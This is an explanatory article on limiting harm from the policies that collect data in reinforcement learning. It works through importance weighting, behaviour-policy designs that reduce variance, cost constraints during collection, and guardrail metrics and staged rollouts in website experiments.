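# Safety constraints on the policies that collect data in reinforcement learning

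## Collecting data to judge a policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. To evaluate or improve a decision rule, someone has to run a rule in the world and record what happens. During that time, the rule's actions affect customers, road users or equipment. Safety constraints on data collection are limits that the rule must meet while it runs.

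### States, actions and value

Suppose the shop can show each visitor one of two offers, free delivery or a coupon. The offer is the *action*. The *state* is whatever the shop knows about the visitor when it chooses the offer (new or returning, on a phone or a laptop). The *reward* is a number the shop records afterwards, here 1 for a sale and 0 for no sale. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

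If today's offer has no effect on later visits, the problem has one step per round, and researchers call it a *bandit*, after the slot machine. If the shop instead follows each customer for a month, and a coupon this week makes the customer wait for another one next week, each action affects the next state, and the problem is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each starting state, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a rule for the reward. "Markov" means that what happens next depends on the past only through the current state and action. One complete run, here the month, is an *episode*, and a bandit is the special case in which every episode lasts one step.

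The *value* of a policy is the total reward it is expected to earn in one episode. (Many papers shrink later rewards by a fixed factor per step before adding them up.) In the one-step shop, let the coupon produce a sale 30% of the time and free delivery 20% of the time, for every kind of visitor. A policy that shows the coupon to a random 80% of visitors then has the value

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.28 sales per visitor.

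The shop does not know the 30% and the 20%, of course, which is why it needs data.

### Target, behaviour and baseline

The shop currently shows everybody free delivery. This is its *baseline policy*, the one it already uses and accepts as safe, also called the production or default policy. The 80% coupon rule is the *target policy*, the one whose value the shop wants to know. The *behaviour policy* is whichever rule runs while the shop collects data. Web researchers call it the logging policy.

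If the shop switches on the 80% rule and counts sales, the target policy is also the behaviour policy, and this is called *on-policy evaluation*. The average reward approaches the policy's true average as more visitors arrive, but the shop has to run an untried rule on real people and may have to wait a long time. *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of Google's data-centre cooling, where one step takes five minutes. At that pace, a million steps on one system would take about nine and a half years.

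*Off-policy evaluation* estimates the target policy's value from data that another policy collected, so the same data can be used to evaluate many candidate policies. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe a streaming platform that keeps revising the system behind the main recommendation on its home page. The platform scores each candidate on logged data before running live tests.

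### Importance weighting

Say the shop collects data by tossing a fair coin for each visitor. The plain average of its records will approach 0.25, which is the value of the coin toss and not of the target policy. *Importance weighting* corrects for this by multiplying each reward by the target policy's probability of the action divided by the behaviour policy's. A coupon sale counts as 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 sales, and a free-delivery sale as 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The expected result per visitor is

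0.5 × 0.3 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28,

the value of the target policy. The coin could have been a biased one. The behaviour probability enters once as the frequency of the offer and once as the divisor, so it cancels, and the estimate is unbiased for any split that gives both offers some chance.

The spread of the estimate is another matter, because there the cancellation is incomplete. If the behaviour policy shows the coupon with probability *b*, the variance contributed by one visitor is

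0.192 / *b* + 0.008 / (1 − *b*) − 0.0784,

where 0.192 is 0.8² × 0.3, 0.008 is 0.2² × 0.2, and 0.0784 is the square of the true value. As *b* shrinks, the first term grows without limit. The usual yardstick is the *mean squared error*, the average squared gap between estimate and truth, which for an unbiased estimate equals the variance. Its square root gives the typical error below.

| Chance of the coupon during collection | Weight on a coupon sale | Variance per visitor | Typical error with 1,000 visitors | Visitors needed to match 1,000 on-policy |
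|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (on-policy) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.014 | 1,000 |
| 0.50 | 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.018 | about 1,600 |
| 0.10 | 8 | 1.85 | 0.043 | about 9,200 |
| 0.01 | 80 | 19.13 | 0.138 | about 94,900 |

In the bottom row, about ten visitors in a thousand see the coupon and about three of them buy. Each sale counts as 80. If one more visitor happened to buy, the estimate would rise from 0.28 to 0.36, so the shop's estimate for the target policy depends almost entirely on a few people.

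The method breaks down when the probability is exactly zero. If the shop uses its old records, in which everybody saw free delivery, the weighted average approaches 0.04, a seventh of the true value, and more records of the same kind will not help. *Coverage* rules this out by requiring the behaviour policy to sometimes take every action that matters to the target policy's value. Chen and colleagues prove that in one-step problems the behaviour policy may skip an action whose reward is zero, because that action adds nothing to the sum. In practice, as the table suggests, a non-zero probability is too weak a condition. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) proposes "strict" coverage, in which every action the target policy might take has a probability above some chosen floor under the behaviour policy.

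The effect is large when there are many actions. Douglas and colleagues simulated a platform with 10,000 possible recommendations and a target policy that chose evenly among the ten best. Uniform logging shows each item with probability 1 in 10,000, so a reward from any of those ten gets a weight of 1,000. Logging that concentrated on the ten items with the highest estimated rewards was as accurate with 1,000 observations as uniform logging was with 100,000. The risk is that concentrated logging never shows a good item whose estimated reward falls outside the top ten.

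Analysts can reduce the variance somewhat after the data are collected. The most common method divides the total weighted reward by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of visitors. If eleven visitors see the coupon instead of ten, and four of them buy, the ordinary estimate jumps to 0.36. The self-normalised estimate is about 0.33, because the extra coupon viewer also increases the divisor. This method introduces a bias, which shrinks as data accumulate. Spear, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits*, still call variance the core challenge of these methods. They also note that when importance sampling is used for numerical integration, the analyst can choose a sampling distribution that keeps the weights small. An analyst given a finished log has no such choice, but someone planning the next round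 of collection does, and statisticians have worked on how to make it well since 1934.

Longer episodes make the difficulty worse. The weight on a whole episode is the product of the ratios at each step, because the probabilities of the next states are the same under both policies and cancel. If the shop makes ten offers in a month by coin toss, a customer who gets ten coupons has a weight of 1.6 to the tenth power, about 110. Chen and colleagues use a *per-decision* version, which weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step, because later actions cannot have influenced it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that if nobody recorded the behaviour probabilities, analysts can estimate them from the data for use in the ratios.

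### A cost beside the reward

So the shop has to show the coupon to some visitors, because it cannot judge the coupon from old records and gets a poor estimate if it shows it very rarely. Suppose the coupon appears as an intrusive pop-up, and 6% of the people who see it unsubscribe from the shop's mailing list, compared with 1% of those who see free delivery. Alongside the reward, the shop can record a separate *cost* of 1 for each visitor who unsubscribes.

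The *cost-value* of a policy is its expected total cost in one episode, defined like the value but with cost in place of reward. Lower is better, and Chen and colleagues use the same convention. *SaVeR* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2024) defines a "constraint-value" for which higher is better, so the inequality in its limit points the other way.

The baseline policy has a cost-value of 0.01, and the target policy has a cost-value of 0.8 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.05. From top to bottom, the four behaviour policies in the table have expected losses of 50, 35, 15 and between 10 and 11 subscribers per 1,000 visitors, while the typical error grows tenfold. In this example, the informative action is also the harmful one. This need not be true in general, but when it is, collecting data more cautiously reduces accuracy.

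Subtracting a penalty from the reward may not keep a policy safe, because the reward can outweigh the penalty. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), an announcement of a set of simulated test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the fare is high enough relative to a fixed fine, the car earns more by driving recklessly. With a separate cost for collisions, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei add that a designer cannot check before training which penalty corresponds to the desired level of safety.

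They also address the objection that people can specify a cost function as badly as a reward function, in which case separating the two only moves the problem. They reply that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can learn costs too, and that a rule such as not striking people should carry over from one task to another. That seems right, but it does not help with a harm that nobody thought to measure. For example, a shop that counts unsubscribes will miss the customers who quietly stop visiting.

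A cost-value is also an average, so a policy that does no damage in 99 of every 100 episodes and 100 units of damage in the other has the same cost-value as one that does one unit in every episode. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish limits on such averages from stricter limits that must hold with probability one, and note that the stricter limits usually reduce reward more.

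### Safe in the end, or safe on the way

Suppose the shop's managers require their final policy to lose no more than 2% of visitors from the mailing list. The shop runs its coin toss on 10,000 people, loses about 350 subscribers, decides that the coupon is not worth it and goes back to free delivery for everyone. The final policy loses 1% and passes. Had the shop shown free delivery throughout, it would have lost about 100 subscribers and ended with the same policy. The test does not count the 250 extra losses because they happened under the coin toss, and the test covers only the final policy's cost-value. A limit on collection has to apply to the behaviour policies, in every episode they run.

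OpenAI gives the example of a factory robot arm that learns to assemble parts and may move at random near workers early in training. It could injure someone during that period, even if it later learns to move safely.

Ray and colleagues therefore measured the safety of the final policy separately from safety during training. Their benchmark has 18 simulated environments in which robots do simple tasks among obstacles. They recorded how far the final policy exceeded the cost limit and the average cost per step over the whole of training, each as a fraction of the figure for PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained with no constraint. Two algorithms with self-adjusting penalties did well on the first measure: TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.018 and PPO-Lagrangian 0.026. On the second measure the order reversed, with 0.265 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.245 for PPO-Lagrangian. The gaps are small and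 rest on three random seeds per environment, so they do not settle which algorithm is safer. The second measure also includes costs that the limit permits. Still, the final policy's score was evidently a poor guide to costs during training. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that an average over training can also hide high early costs if a long period of low costs follows.

Most methods have aimed to make the policy safe by the end of training. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, described safety during training as an open problem, although much research already produced policies that were safe afterwards. Three years later, Wachi and colleagues sorted published algorithms by when their safety guarantees apply. Among the methods they list that learn by interaction under a limit on expected total cost, only DOPE has a guarantee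 that covers training. They count algorithms that learn from a fixed dataset as safe during training because these algorithms don't interact with the environment. That is fair to the algorithms, but any harm done by the behaviour policy that collected the dataset happened before training began.

More recent work states the stricter requirement explicitly. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) allows poor reward during learning but requires the expected cost to stay under the limit in every episode. A cautious policy takes over when the predicted cost gets too high. Mukherjee and colleagues, who aim to evaluate a policy rather than improve one, also require their constraint to hold throughout data collection.

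Researchers have defined the safety limit in three ways. One is as a fixed number, such as at most 20 lost subscribers per 1,000 visitors; Ray and colleagues and Wendl and colleagues do this. Mukherjee and colleagues set the limit relative to the baseline policy, and require the behaviour policies together to achieve at least a set share of what the baseline would have achieved over the same episodes. Chen and colleagues set it relative to the target policy, and let the behaviour policy's expected cost exceed the target policy's by no more than a chosen percentage, which may be zero.

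## Choosing actions to reduce estimation error, 1934 to 2026

The three behaviour policies that did worse than on-policy evaluation in the shop's table all showed the coupon less often than the target policy does. If the shop shows it more often, to 83% of visitors, the variance per visitor falls from the on-policy figure of 0.2016 to 0.2000, which is too small a gain to justify redesigning a test. In other problems, a different mix of actions cuts the variance to a tenth. The rule for finding the best mix comes from survey statistics.

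### Neyman's allocation rule

A survey team with a fixed number of interviews must decide how many to conduct in each group, or stratum, of the population. The standard advice was to interview in proportion to each stratum's size. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, showed that the sampling error is smallest when the number of interviews in each stratum is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the answers within it. If everybody in a stratum would give the same answer, one interview there is enough.

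Suppose a survey divides 100 interviews between two strata of equal size, with standard deviations of 10 and 30. An even split gives the estimated average a variance of 5. Neyman's rule assigns 25 interviews to the first stratum and 75 to the second, which reduces the variance to 4. But the team has to know the standard deviations beforehand, and if it reverses the two assignments by mistake, the variance rises to 9.3. Neyman wrote in the same paper that a preliminary enquiry can supply the standard deviations, but warned that a wrong adjustment may do worse than proportional sampling, which he considered the best general advice for anyone who lacks them.

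Statisticians have disagreed about who first found some of the basic results of sampling theory. Fienberg and Tanur (1995) describe this dispute and still credit the 1934 paper with a pivotal role in turning the mathematics into plans for real surveys.

The rule carries over to policies if actions replace strata, the target policy's probabilities replace sizes, and rewards replace answers. Sampling in proportion to size is then on-policy evaluation. Carpentier and co-workers derived this version for bandits in 2015, and *ReVar* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2022) sets it out. The analyst averages each action's rewards, weights the averages by the target policy's probabilities and adds them up. The error is smallest when the behaviour policy takes each action in proportion to its target probability times the standard deviation of its reward.

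In one of their simulations, the target policy in every state takes a steady action 95% of the time (reward variance 0.01) and a noisy one 5% of the time (variance 20). Multiplying each action's probability by the standard deviation of its reward gives 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 and 0.05 × 4.47 = 0.224. For a single decision of this kind, the best behaviour policy therefore takes the noisy action about 70% of the time instead of 5%, which cuts the variance of the estimate to a tenth of what it would be under the target policy.

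### The best one-step policy under importance weighting

Importance weighting needs a slightly different rule because it adds up weighted rewards without first averaging the rewards for each action. Its estimate therefore also depends on which actions happened to be sampled.

Let *p*(*a*) be the target policy's probability of action *a*, *b*(*a*) the behaviour policy's probability, and *μ*(*a*) and *σ*(*a*)² the mean and variance of the action's reward. One observation contributes the reward times *p*(*a*) / *b*(*a*). Its variance is the average of its square minus the square of its average. The average is the target policy's value whatever *b* is, so only the average square matters. The average squared reward of an action is *μ*(*a*)² + *σ*(*a*)². Multiplying by the squared weight and by the frequency *b*(*a*), and adding over the actions, gives

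Σ *p*(*a*)² × (*μ*(*a*)² + *σ*(*a*)²) / *b*(*a*).

Moving a little probability onto action *a* reduces this sum at the rate *p*(*a*)² × (*μ*(*a*)² + *σ*(*a*)²) / *b*(*a*)². If the rate were higher for one action than for another, moving probability between them would reduce the sum further, so at the minimum the rates are equal. That makes *b*(*a*)² proportional to the numerator, and therefore

*b*(*a*) ∝ *p*(*a*) × √(*μ*(*a*)² + *σ*(*a*)²),

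where the sign ∝ means "in proportion to", with the probabilities scaled to add up to 1. For a sale-or-no-sale reward the term under the root is simply the sales rate. The shop's products are 0.8 × √0.3 = 0.438 and 0.2 × √0.2 = 0.089, hence the 83%.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design*, give the rule for rewards without noise, where the root reduces to the absolute value of the mean reward. If all the rewards have the same sign, the variance is zero. For example, suppose two actions give rewards of 1 and 3, and the target policy chooses each with probability 1/2, so its value is 2. The rule chooses them with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. The reward of 1 gets a weight of 2 and the reward of 3 gets a weight of 2/3, so both weighted rewards equal 2. A single observation therefore gives the exact value, but setting these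 probabilities requires already knowing both rewards.

When rewards are noisy, leaving out the variance term can make the estimate worse than on-policy evaluation would. Suppose the target policy chooses with equal probability between an action that always gives a reward of 1 and an action whose reward averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 10. The noise-free formula gives the second action a probability of 9%, and the variance of the estimate is 275, compared with 50 for on-policy evaluation. The full formula gives it a probability of 91%, and the variance is 30.

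### Searching by gradient descent

In a problem with several steps, an action also matters because of the states it leads to, so a list of rewards is not enough to determine the best action probabilities. Hanna, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search*, proposed searching for them during the evaluation. They believed they were the first to adapt the behaviour policy for this purpose in reinforcement learning.

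Their method starts with the target policy, written as a function with adjustable parameters. It runs a batch of episodes and multiplies each episode's total reward by its importance weight. It then adjusts the parameters to make the actions in each episode more likely, by an amount that depends on the square of that weighted total. An episode affects the parameters more if its reward is large or if the behaviour policy produces it too rarely compared with the target policy. As the episode becomes more likely, its weight shrinks, and so does its effect. Every batch gives an unbiased estimate, so the final estimate can use data from all of them.

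The method needs the target policy's parameters and a step size, but no model of the environment. On a grid of 16 squares, Hanna and colleagues evaluated a half-trained policy and a fully trained one. After the search, they collected 100 more episodes with the improved behaviour policy. The mean squared error was 85% lower than with 100 on-policy episodes for the half-trained policy and 31% lower for the fully trained one. Those figures exclude the search; over the whole run, the gain for the fully trained policy was marginal. That policy's rewards varied less from episode to episode, so there was less error to remove.

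In another test, the first state had an action that ended the episode with a reward of 50. The less often the target policy took this action, the larger the share of the variance that the search removed. No search helps when the noise doesn't depend on the actions, as in a task where a random event multiplies the rewards by 1,000 whatever the policy does.

The step size is difficult to choose in practice. If it is too large, the search can move to a worse behaviour policy, whose noisier data then make the next step less reliable. Chen and colleagues point out that the step sizes in the 2017 experiments differed by a factor of up to 100,000 between environments, and that finding a suitable one uses up the online data the method is supposed to save.

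### Correcting the sample as it grows

In *Robust On-Policy Sampling for Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Zhong, Zhang and colleagues kept the target policy's proportions and addressed a different source of error, chance variation in how often each action is taken. Running the target policy produces the right proportions only in the long run. A policy that takes action A with probability 0.2 should take it once in five visits to a state, but by chance it may take it twice.

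In one example, the target policy chooses evenly between two actions worth 2 and 4, so its value is 3. After three episodes, the log contains two 2s and one 4. If the target policy also chooses the action in the fourth episode, the expected average is 2.75. If the experimenter deliberately takes the action worth 4, the average is exactly 3. Although that fourth episode is off-policy, it makes the data match the target policy more closely than another on-policy episode would be expected to.

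Robust on-policy sampling reduces estimation error by adjusting the policy's parameters at every step to make actions that are over-represented in the log less likely. The analyst then takes a plain average, without importance weights. The method requires the target policy's parameters, a record of past actions and a step size, but no knowledge of the rewards. In a simplified version that always takes the most under-represented action, the divergence between the logged and intended action proportions in a state shrinks as 1/n², where n is the number of visits to that state, compared with 1/n under ordinary sampling.

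Zhong and colleagues tested the method on a bandit, a grid and two versions of a pole-balancing task. In all four, its error was lower than that of on-policy sampling and gradient search. When they started with 100 episodes from a slightly different policy, the method also chose new actions that brought the combined data to the target policy's proportions. The advantage disappeared as they made the rewards noisier, because matching the proportions does not reduce the noise in each action's rewards. In the pole-balancing task, the largest step size they tried made the method diverge.

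### Working backwards through a tree

Robust on-policy sampling treats a noisy action like any other. Mukherjee and colleagues instead extended Neyman's rule to several steps, for problems shaped like a tree, where only one sequence of actions leads to each state. They start at the last step, where each state is an ordinary bandit, and take each action in proportion to its target probability times its standard deviation. The sum of those products, *B*, measures how much uncertainty the state contributes. One step earlier, the rule is

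*b*(*a*) ∝ *p*(*a*) × √(*σ*(*a*)² + the average of *B*² over the states that *a* may lead to),

and the sum of the new products is the *B* of that earlier state. (If the problem discounts later rewards, the second term shrinks accordingly.) Repeating this up to the root gives the best proportions everywhere.

In one example, the target policy chooses evenly between two actions at every state. At the root, the rewards of actions 1 and 2 have variances of 400 and 600. Based on that step alone, the behaviour policy should choose action 2 55% of the time. But action 1 leads to a state where both actions' rewards have a variance of 400, while action 2 leads to one where both have a variance of 4. The values of *B* at these states are 20 and 2, which gives √(400 + 20²) = 28.3 for action 1 and √(600 + 2²) = 24.6 for action 2. The behaviour policy should therefore choose action 1 53.5% of the time,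 because the greater variance of the later rewards outweighs the smaller variance of the first.

The exact rule requires the variance of every reward and the probability of every transition. The ReVar algorithm estimates both as it collects data. It uses a deliberately high estimate of each standard deviation so that it does not neglect actions it has rarely tried, and at each step it takes the action furthest behind its intended share. Mukherjee and colleagues compared ReVar with an ideal planner that is given the variances. With *n* observations, the error of any method shrinks no faster than 1/*n*, but the gap between ReVar's error and the ideal planner's shrinks roughly as 1/*n*^1.5, so a hundred times more data reduces the gap about a thousandfold. The proof assumes that the transition probabilities are known and that each action leads to one fixed next state.

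In the simulation with the steady and the noisy action, on a tree of 15 states, ReVar eventually matched the ideal planner, while on-policy sampling had a much higher error. Requiring a tree is a severe restriction because most problems allow several routes to the same state. The best proportions early on then depend on the best proportions later, and vice versa. Mukherjee and colleagues could not solve that circular problem exactly. They ignored the extra routes and applied the tree rule to a grid, where the error was still lower than with on-policy sampling.

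### Learning the design from old logs

Gradient search and ReVar both use the data they collect to learn how to collect more. Many organisations already have logs. These may be too patchy to estimate the target policy's value reliably, but Liu and colleagues use them to identify which actions are worth trying.

They first derive the best behaviour policy for per-decision importance weighting in any problem with a fixed number of steps. As in the one-step case, each action's probability is proportional to its target probability times a square root. Here the root is taken of the sum of three terms: the square of the total reward expected from that point on, the variance from not knowing the next state, and the variance that remains in later steps. The calculation runs backwards from the last step and needs the transition probabilities, which are hard to estimate in a large or unpredictable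 environment.

The practical version chooses each step's probabilities as if the target policy were going to make all the later decisions. The quantity under the square root is then the average squared total reward from that step on, so the formula is the one-step rule with "reward" replaced by "all the reward still to come". This average can be learned without a transition model. Let *r* be the reward now, *g* the total reward after this step, and *q* the expected total from now on. Squaring *r* + *g* gives *r*² + 2*rg* + *g*². The average of *g* is *q* − *r*, so the first two terms average to 2*rq* − *r*², and the average of *g*² is the same quantity one step later. The average squared total therefore behaves like the value of the target policy in a problem where the reward is 2*rq* − *r*², and any standard method for estimating values from logs can estimate it.

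The logs may consist of single steps rather than whole episodes, and the policies that produced them can be unknown. Liu and colleagues prove that the practical version, computed exactly, never has a higher variance than on-policy evaluation. They report that in their tests, which included matching arriving requests to limited resources, it needed substantially fewer online episodes than on-policy evaluation and earlier designs. In 2024, Chen and colleagues, whose team shares members with Liu's, called it the best existing method.

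The guarantee assumes exact quantities, but a real design has to estimate them. Errors in these estimates leave the final result unbiased as long as the behaviour policy keeps coverage, but they can increase its variance, as mixing up the strata would in Neyman's survey. The risk is greatest for actions that rarely appear in the logs.

### When the simulator is wrong

Engineers often search for a behaviour policy in a simulator and then use it in the real system. *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, August 2026) addresses the case where the simulator's transition probabilities are wrong. The user specifies a set of plausible transition models. An inner loop searches this set for the model that maximises the estimate's variance, and an outer loop adjusts the behaviour policy to reduce that worst-case variance. An optional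 penalty discourages the inner loop from choosing models far from the original simulator.

The experiments compared the new method with on-policy evaluation, gradient search and robust on-policy sampling on randomly generated problems with 30 states and 15 actions, and on a stock-ordering task. Each behaviour policy was first tested on the transition model that was worst for it. Variance rose least for the new method. It rose more for gradient search and robust on-policy sampling than for on-policy evaluation, so these two methods were more fragile than the simple alternative, even though they were designed to reduce variance. In a second test, all four were run on the model that was worst for on-policy evaluation, and the new method had a lower variance than on-policy evaluation. This test was less demanding because the model was not chosen to be the worst for the new method. The experiments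 did not include the design from old logs.

Chen, Luo and colleagues prove that the two loops approach the best worst-case variance, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of iterations. The proof covers a simpler class of policies than the neural networks in the experiments. The constant in the bound grows exponentially with the length of the episode because it contains the largest single-step weight raised to twice the number of steps. For the shop's coin toss over ten offers, this factor is about 12,000.

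"Robust" here refers only to accuracy. The inner loop searches for the transition model that gives the estimate the highest variance, which may not be the one where the behaviour policy does the most damage.

### An objective with no term for harm

The formulas so far depend on the target policy's probabilities, the rewards and the transitions, but not on a cost. Chen and colleagues raised this objection to the earlier designs in 2024, giving the example of a behaviour policy that reduces variance but unexpectedly overheats a data centre.

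In a simplified example, a data centre's controller chooses every hour between a standard and an experimental cooling setting, and the choice has no effect on later hours. Both settings save an average of 1 unit of energy per hour, with a standard deviation of 1 under the standard setting and 10 under the experimental one. The target policy uses the experimental setting 5% of the time. The servers overheat in 2% of the hours under the experimental setting and never under the standard one.

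The one-step rule gives a weight of 0.95 × √(1 + 1) = 1.34 to the standard setting and 0.05 × √(1 + 100) = 0.50 to the experimental one, so the lowest-variance policy uses the experimental setting 0.50 / (1.34 + 0.50) = 27% of the time.

| Behaviour policy | Time on the experimental setting | Variance per hour | Overheatings in 1,000 hours | Hours needed to match 1,000 on-policy | Overheatings in that time |
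|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target policy | 5% | 5.95 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Lowest-variance policy | 27% | 2.41 | 5.4 | about 405 | 2.2 |

The last two columns account for the lowest-variance policy finishing sooner. It reaches the same accuracy in 40% of the time but still overheats the servers about twice as often in total. This result depends on the numbers, and a shorter test could do less harm in total if the standard setting also did some. The rule would still choose 27% in that case, and also if the experimental setting overheated the servers every time.

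With several steps, harm can also occur long after the decision that causes it. The tree rule favours actions that lead to uncertain states, so it can raise the probability of a first action that is harmless in itself but leads to harm later. Robust on-policy sampling is a partial exception. It steers the data towards the proportions expected under the target policy, so in theory its average harm approaches that of the target policy, which is acceptable only if the target policy is safe.

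Survey statisticians can include costs when they allocate a sample. *Neyman allocation*, a definition from Poland's statistical office (GUS), makes the number of people sampled in a stratum also inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per interview there. If an hour on the experimental setting were assigned 100 times the cost of a standard hour, a similar rule would cut its share relative to the standard setting by a factor of ten. But assigning a cost, like the self-driving car's fixed fine, puts no upper limit on the number of overheatings. A constraint sets that limit by restricting the search for the lowest variance to behaviour policies that meet it.

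## Website experiments and the cost of showing people worse options

Web companies had to limit data collection earlier than most other users of these methods, but medicine had to even earlier. *Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites designs from 1990 and 1998 for early-stage drug trials that cap the expected harm while doctors raise the dose.

A firm can change its website in software, record how visitors respond and repeat this with thousands of people. Those people are also its customers, and most of the ideas it tries on them don't work. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, report that only a third of the ideas tested on Microsoft's platform improved the metric they were meant to improve. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* (2025) reports that about 12% of experiments produce a winner in the two parts of the company that run about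 80% of its experiments. Results there skew negative because improving a mature product takes a very good idea, while a bug is enough to make it worse. A firm also knows what its production policy earns, so it can state the shortfall during a test in sales or money.

### From a few users to half of them

In an A/B test, the firm randomly assigns each user to the *control*, usually the existing version, or the *treatment*, the changed one. Users see the same version on every visit, and the estimated effect is the difference between the two groups' averages. The test amounts to two simultaneous on-policy evaluations, one of the baseline policy and one of the target policy. An even split gives the most precise comparison for a given number of users, but Kohavi and Longbotham recommend first giving the treatment to smaller percentages of users while the firm checks for egregious errors.

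Companies call this gradual widening a phased release, a staged rollout or a ramp-up. Apple's App Store offers one on a fixed seven-day schedule. A slow schedule exposes fewer people to a bad change but delays a good one. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes the choice as a balance of speed, quality and risk.

*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) replaces the schedule with a loss budget. The effect of a release is the sum, over all treated users, of the outcome under the new version minus the outcome under the old one, and a negative sum is a loss. Each user sees only one version, so the firm has to estimate this sum. The firm chooses a budget and a small probability of exceeding it, then divides that probability among the stages. A 5% risk split evenly over five stages leaves about 1% for each. Before each stage, the algorithm finds the largest treatment group, up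 to half of the users, that keeps the risk within that stage's share.

Suppose the shop from the earlier examples, with its sales rate of 20%, tests a redesigned checkout page and is willing to lose 50 sales. Its initial guess is that the redesign makes no difference, give or take 5 percentage points (one standard deviation). In the worst 1% of cases the redesign would then cost 11.6 sales per 100 visitors, so the first stage can include about 430 people. If they buy at the usual rate, the uncertainty shrinks to 1.8 points and the second stage can add about 760. If the best estimate after the first stage is instead a loss of 5 points, the second stage can add only about 110. (The full formula also allows for chance differences between individual visitors, which makes the groups smaller.)

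The first stage depends entirely on the initial guess. A shop that wrongly put the uncertainty at 1 point would start with about 2,150 people. The method also assumes that the version one user sees does not affect another user's behaviour.

### Metrics that must not fall

Judging a change by a single metric can miss the harm it does elsewhere. When Microsoft's search engine Bing added extra links to its advertisements, revenue rose, but pages loaded more slowly and user engagement fell. The team compensated by showing fewer ads per search. Kohavi and Longbotham write that the change then had a neutral effect on users and still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year.

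Firms call the measures that must not get worse *guardrail metrics*. Every experiment at Spotify must monitor a common set of them, such as app stability and core engagement, and others specific to the feature being tested (Rydberg, 2026, *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*). On the mobile home screen, where 58 teams ran 520 experiments in one year, Spotify sets the required guardrails for the whole screen so that no team can skip them by accident.

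Rydberg's post is inconsistent about what the 42% in its title counts. It first attributes all of these rollbacks to guardrails, but later includes features that merely failed to improve their target. The post also advertises Spotify's commercial testing platform, which is another reason for caution. Under either explanation, a large share of the changes that passed internal review turned out not to be worth keeping after real users had seen them.

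A fall in a guardrail metric does not always end the test. Rydberg says it should prompt an investigation and that the decision remains a judgement call. *AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents that run live tests on a recommender system. In these tests, a severe deterioration blocks the change, a moderate one goes to a human reviewer, and some metrics are only for observation.

Someone still has to decide how much of a fall is too much. Many platforms approve changes that are meant to have no effect on users, such as software upgrades, if the confidence interval for the effect includes zero. Alcain and colleagues, who work at Meta, object that this rule gets easier to pass as the data get worse. They propose to limit the *expected loss*, which is the probability that the change does harm multiplied by the average size of the harm if it does. With an estimate *m* and a standard error *s*, and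 no prior information, it equals

*s* × φ(*m*/*s*) − *m* × Φ(−*m*/*s*),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the area to its left.

Suppose one test estimates no change in the metric, with a standard error of 3%, and another estimates a fall of 0.2%, with a standard error of 0.05%. Under the usual rule, the first passes and the second fails. The expected losses are 1.2% and 0.2%, so a 1% limit on expected loss would reverse both decisions.

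Alcain and colleagues chose that 1% limit because it reproduced an expert committee's decisions on 17 past experiments, 14 approved and three blocked. When they judged each experiment using a limit set from the other 16, the rule still approved all 14 but blocked only two of the three. This evidence is weak because the committee had blocked so few experiments. A simpler limit on the probability of harm did equally well, because the experiments happened to have similar precision.

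That limit applies to the launch, after the test has ended. To protect people during the test, the firm has to check the results as they arrive, and each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. Kohavi and Longbotham warn that interim checks require statistical corrections.

### Users, advertisers and the firm

Some of the loss falls on people outside the firm. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes three parties in search advertising: users, advertisers and the publisher that runs the search engine. Users who see too many irrelevant ads learn to ignore ads or switch to a competitor. More clicks per page usually benefit both advertiser and publisher, while more revenue per page often benefits the publisher at the advertiser's expense. A limit on the publisher's lost revenue therefore does little to protect advertisers.

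Bottou and colleagues also measured how much is lost by randomising to collect data. On Bing, an ad needed a minimum score, the *reserve*, to appear in the prominent position above the search results. For five weeks, the team multiplied the reserves on each page by a random number that averaged 1 and lay between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. They then applied importance weighting to the resulting log of 22 million pages to estimate what would have happened under other reserves. The estimates closely matched the results of a separate live test in which the reserves were about 18% lower.

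A control group ran the unmodified system over the same weeks. The randomised pages had slightly more prominent ads than the control pages, but the differences in clicks and revenue were not statistically significant, so collecting the data cost the publisher little. The effect on users is less certain, because the team randomised individual page views rather than people. No user consistently saw the randomised version, so the team could not tell whether it would have made users return less often.

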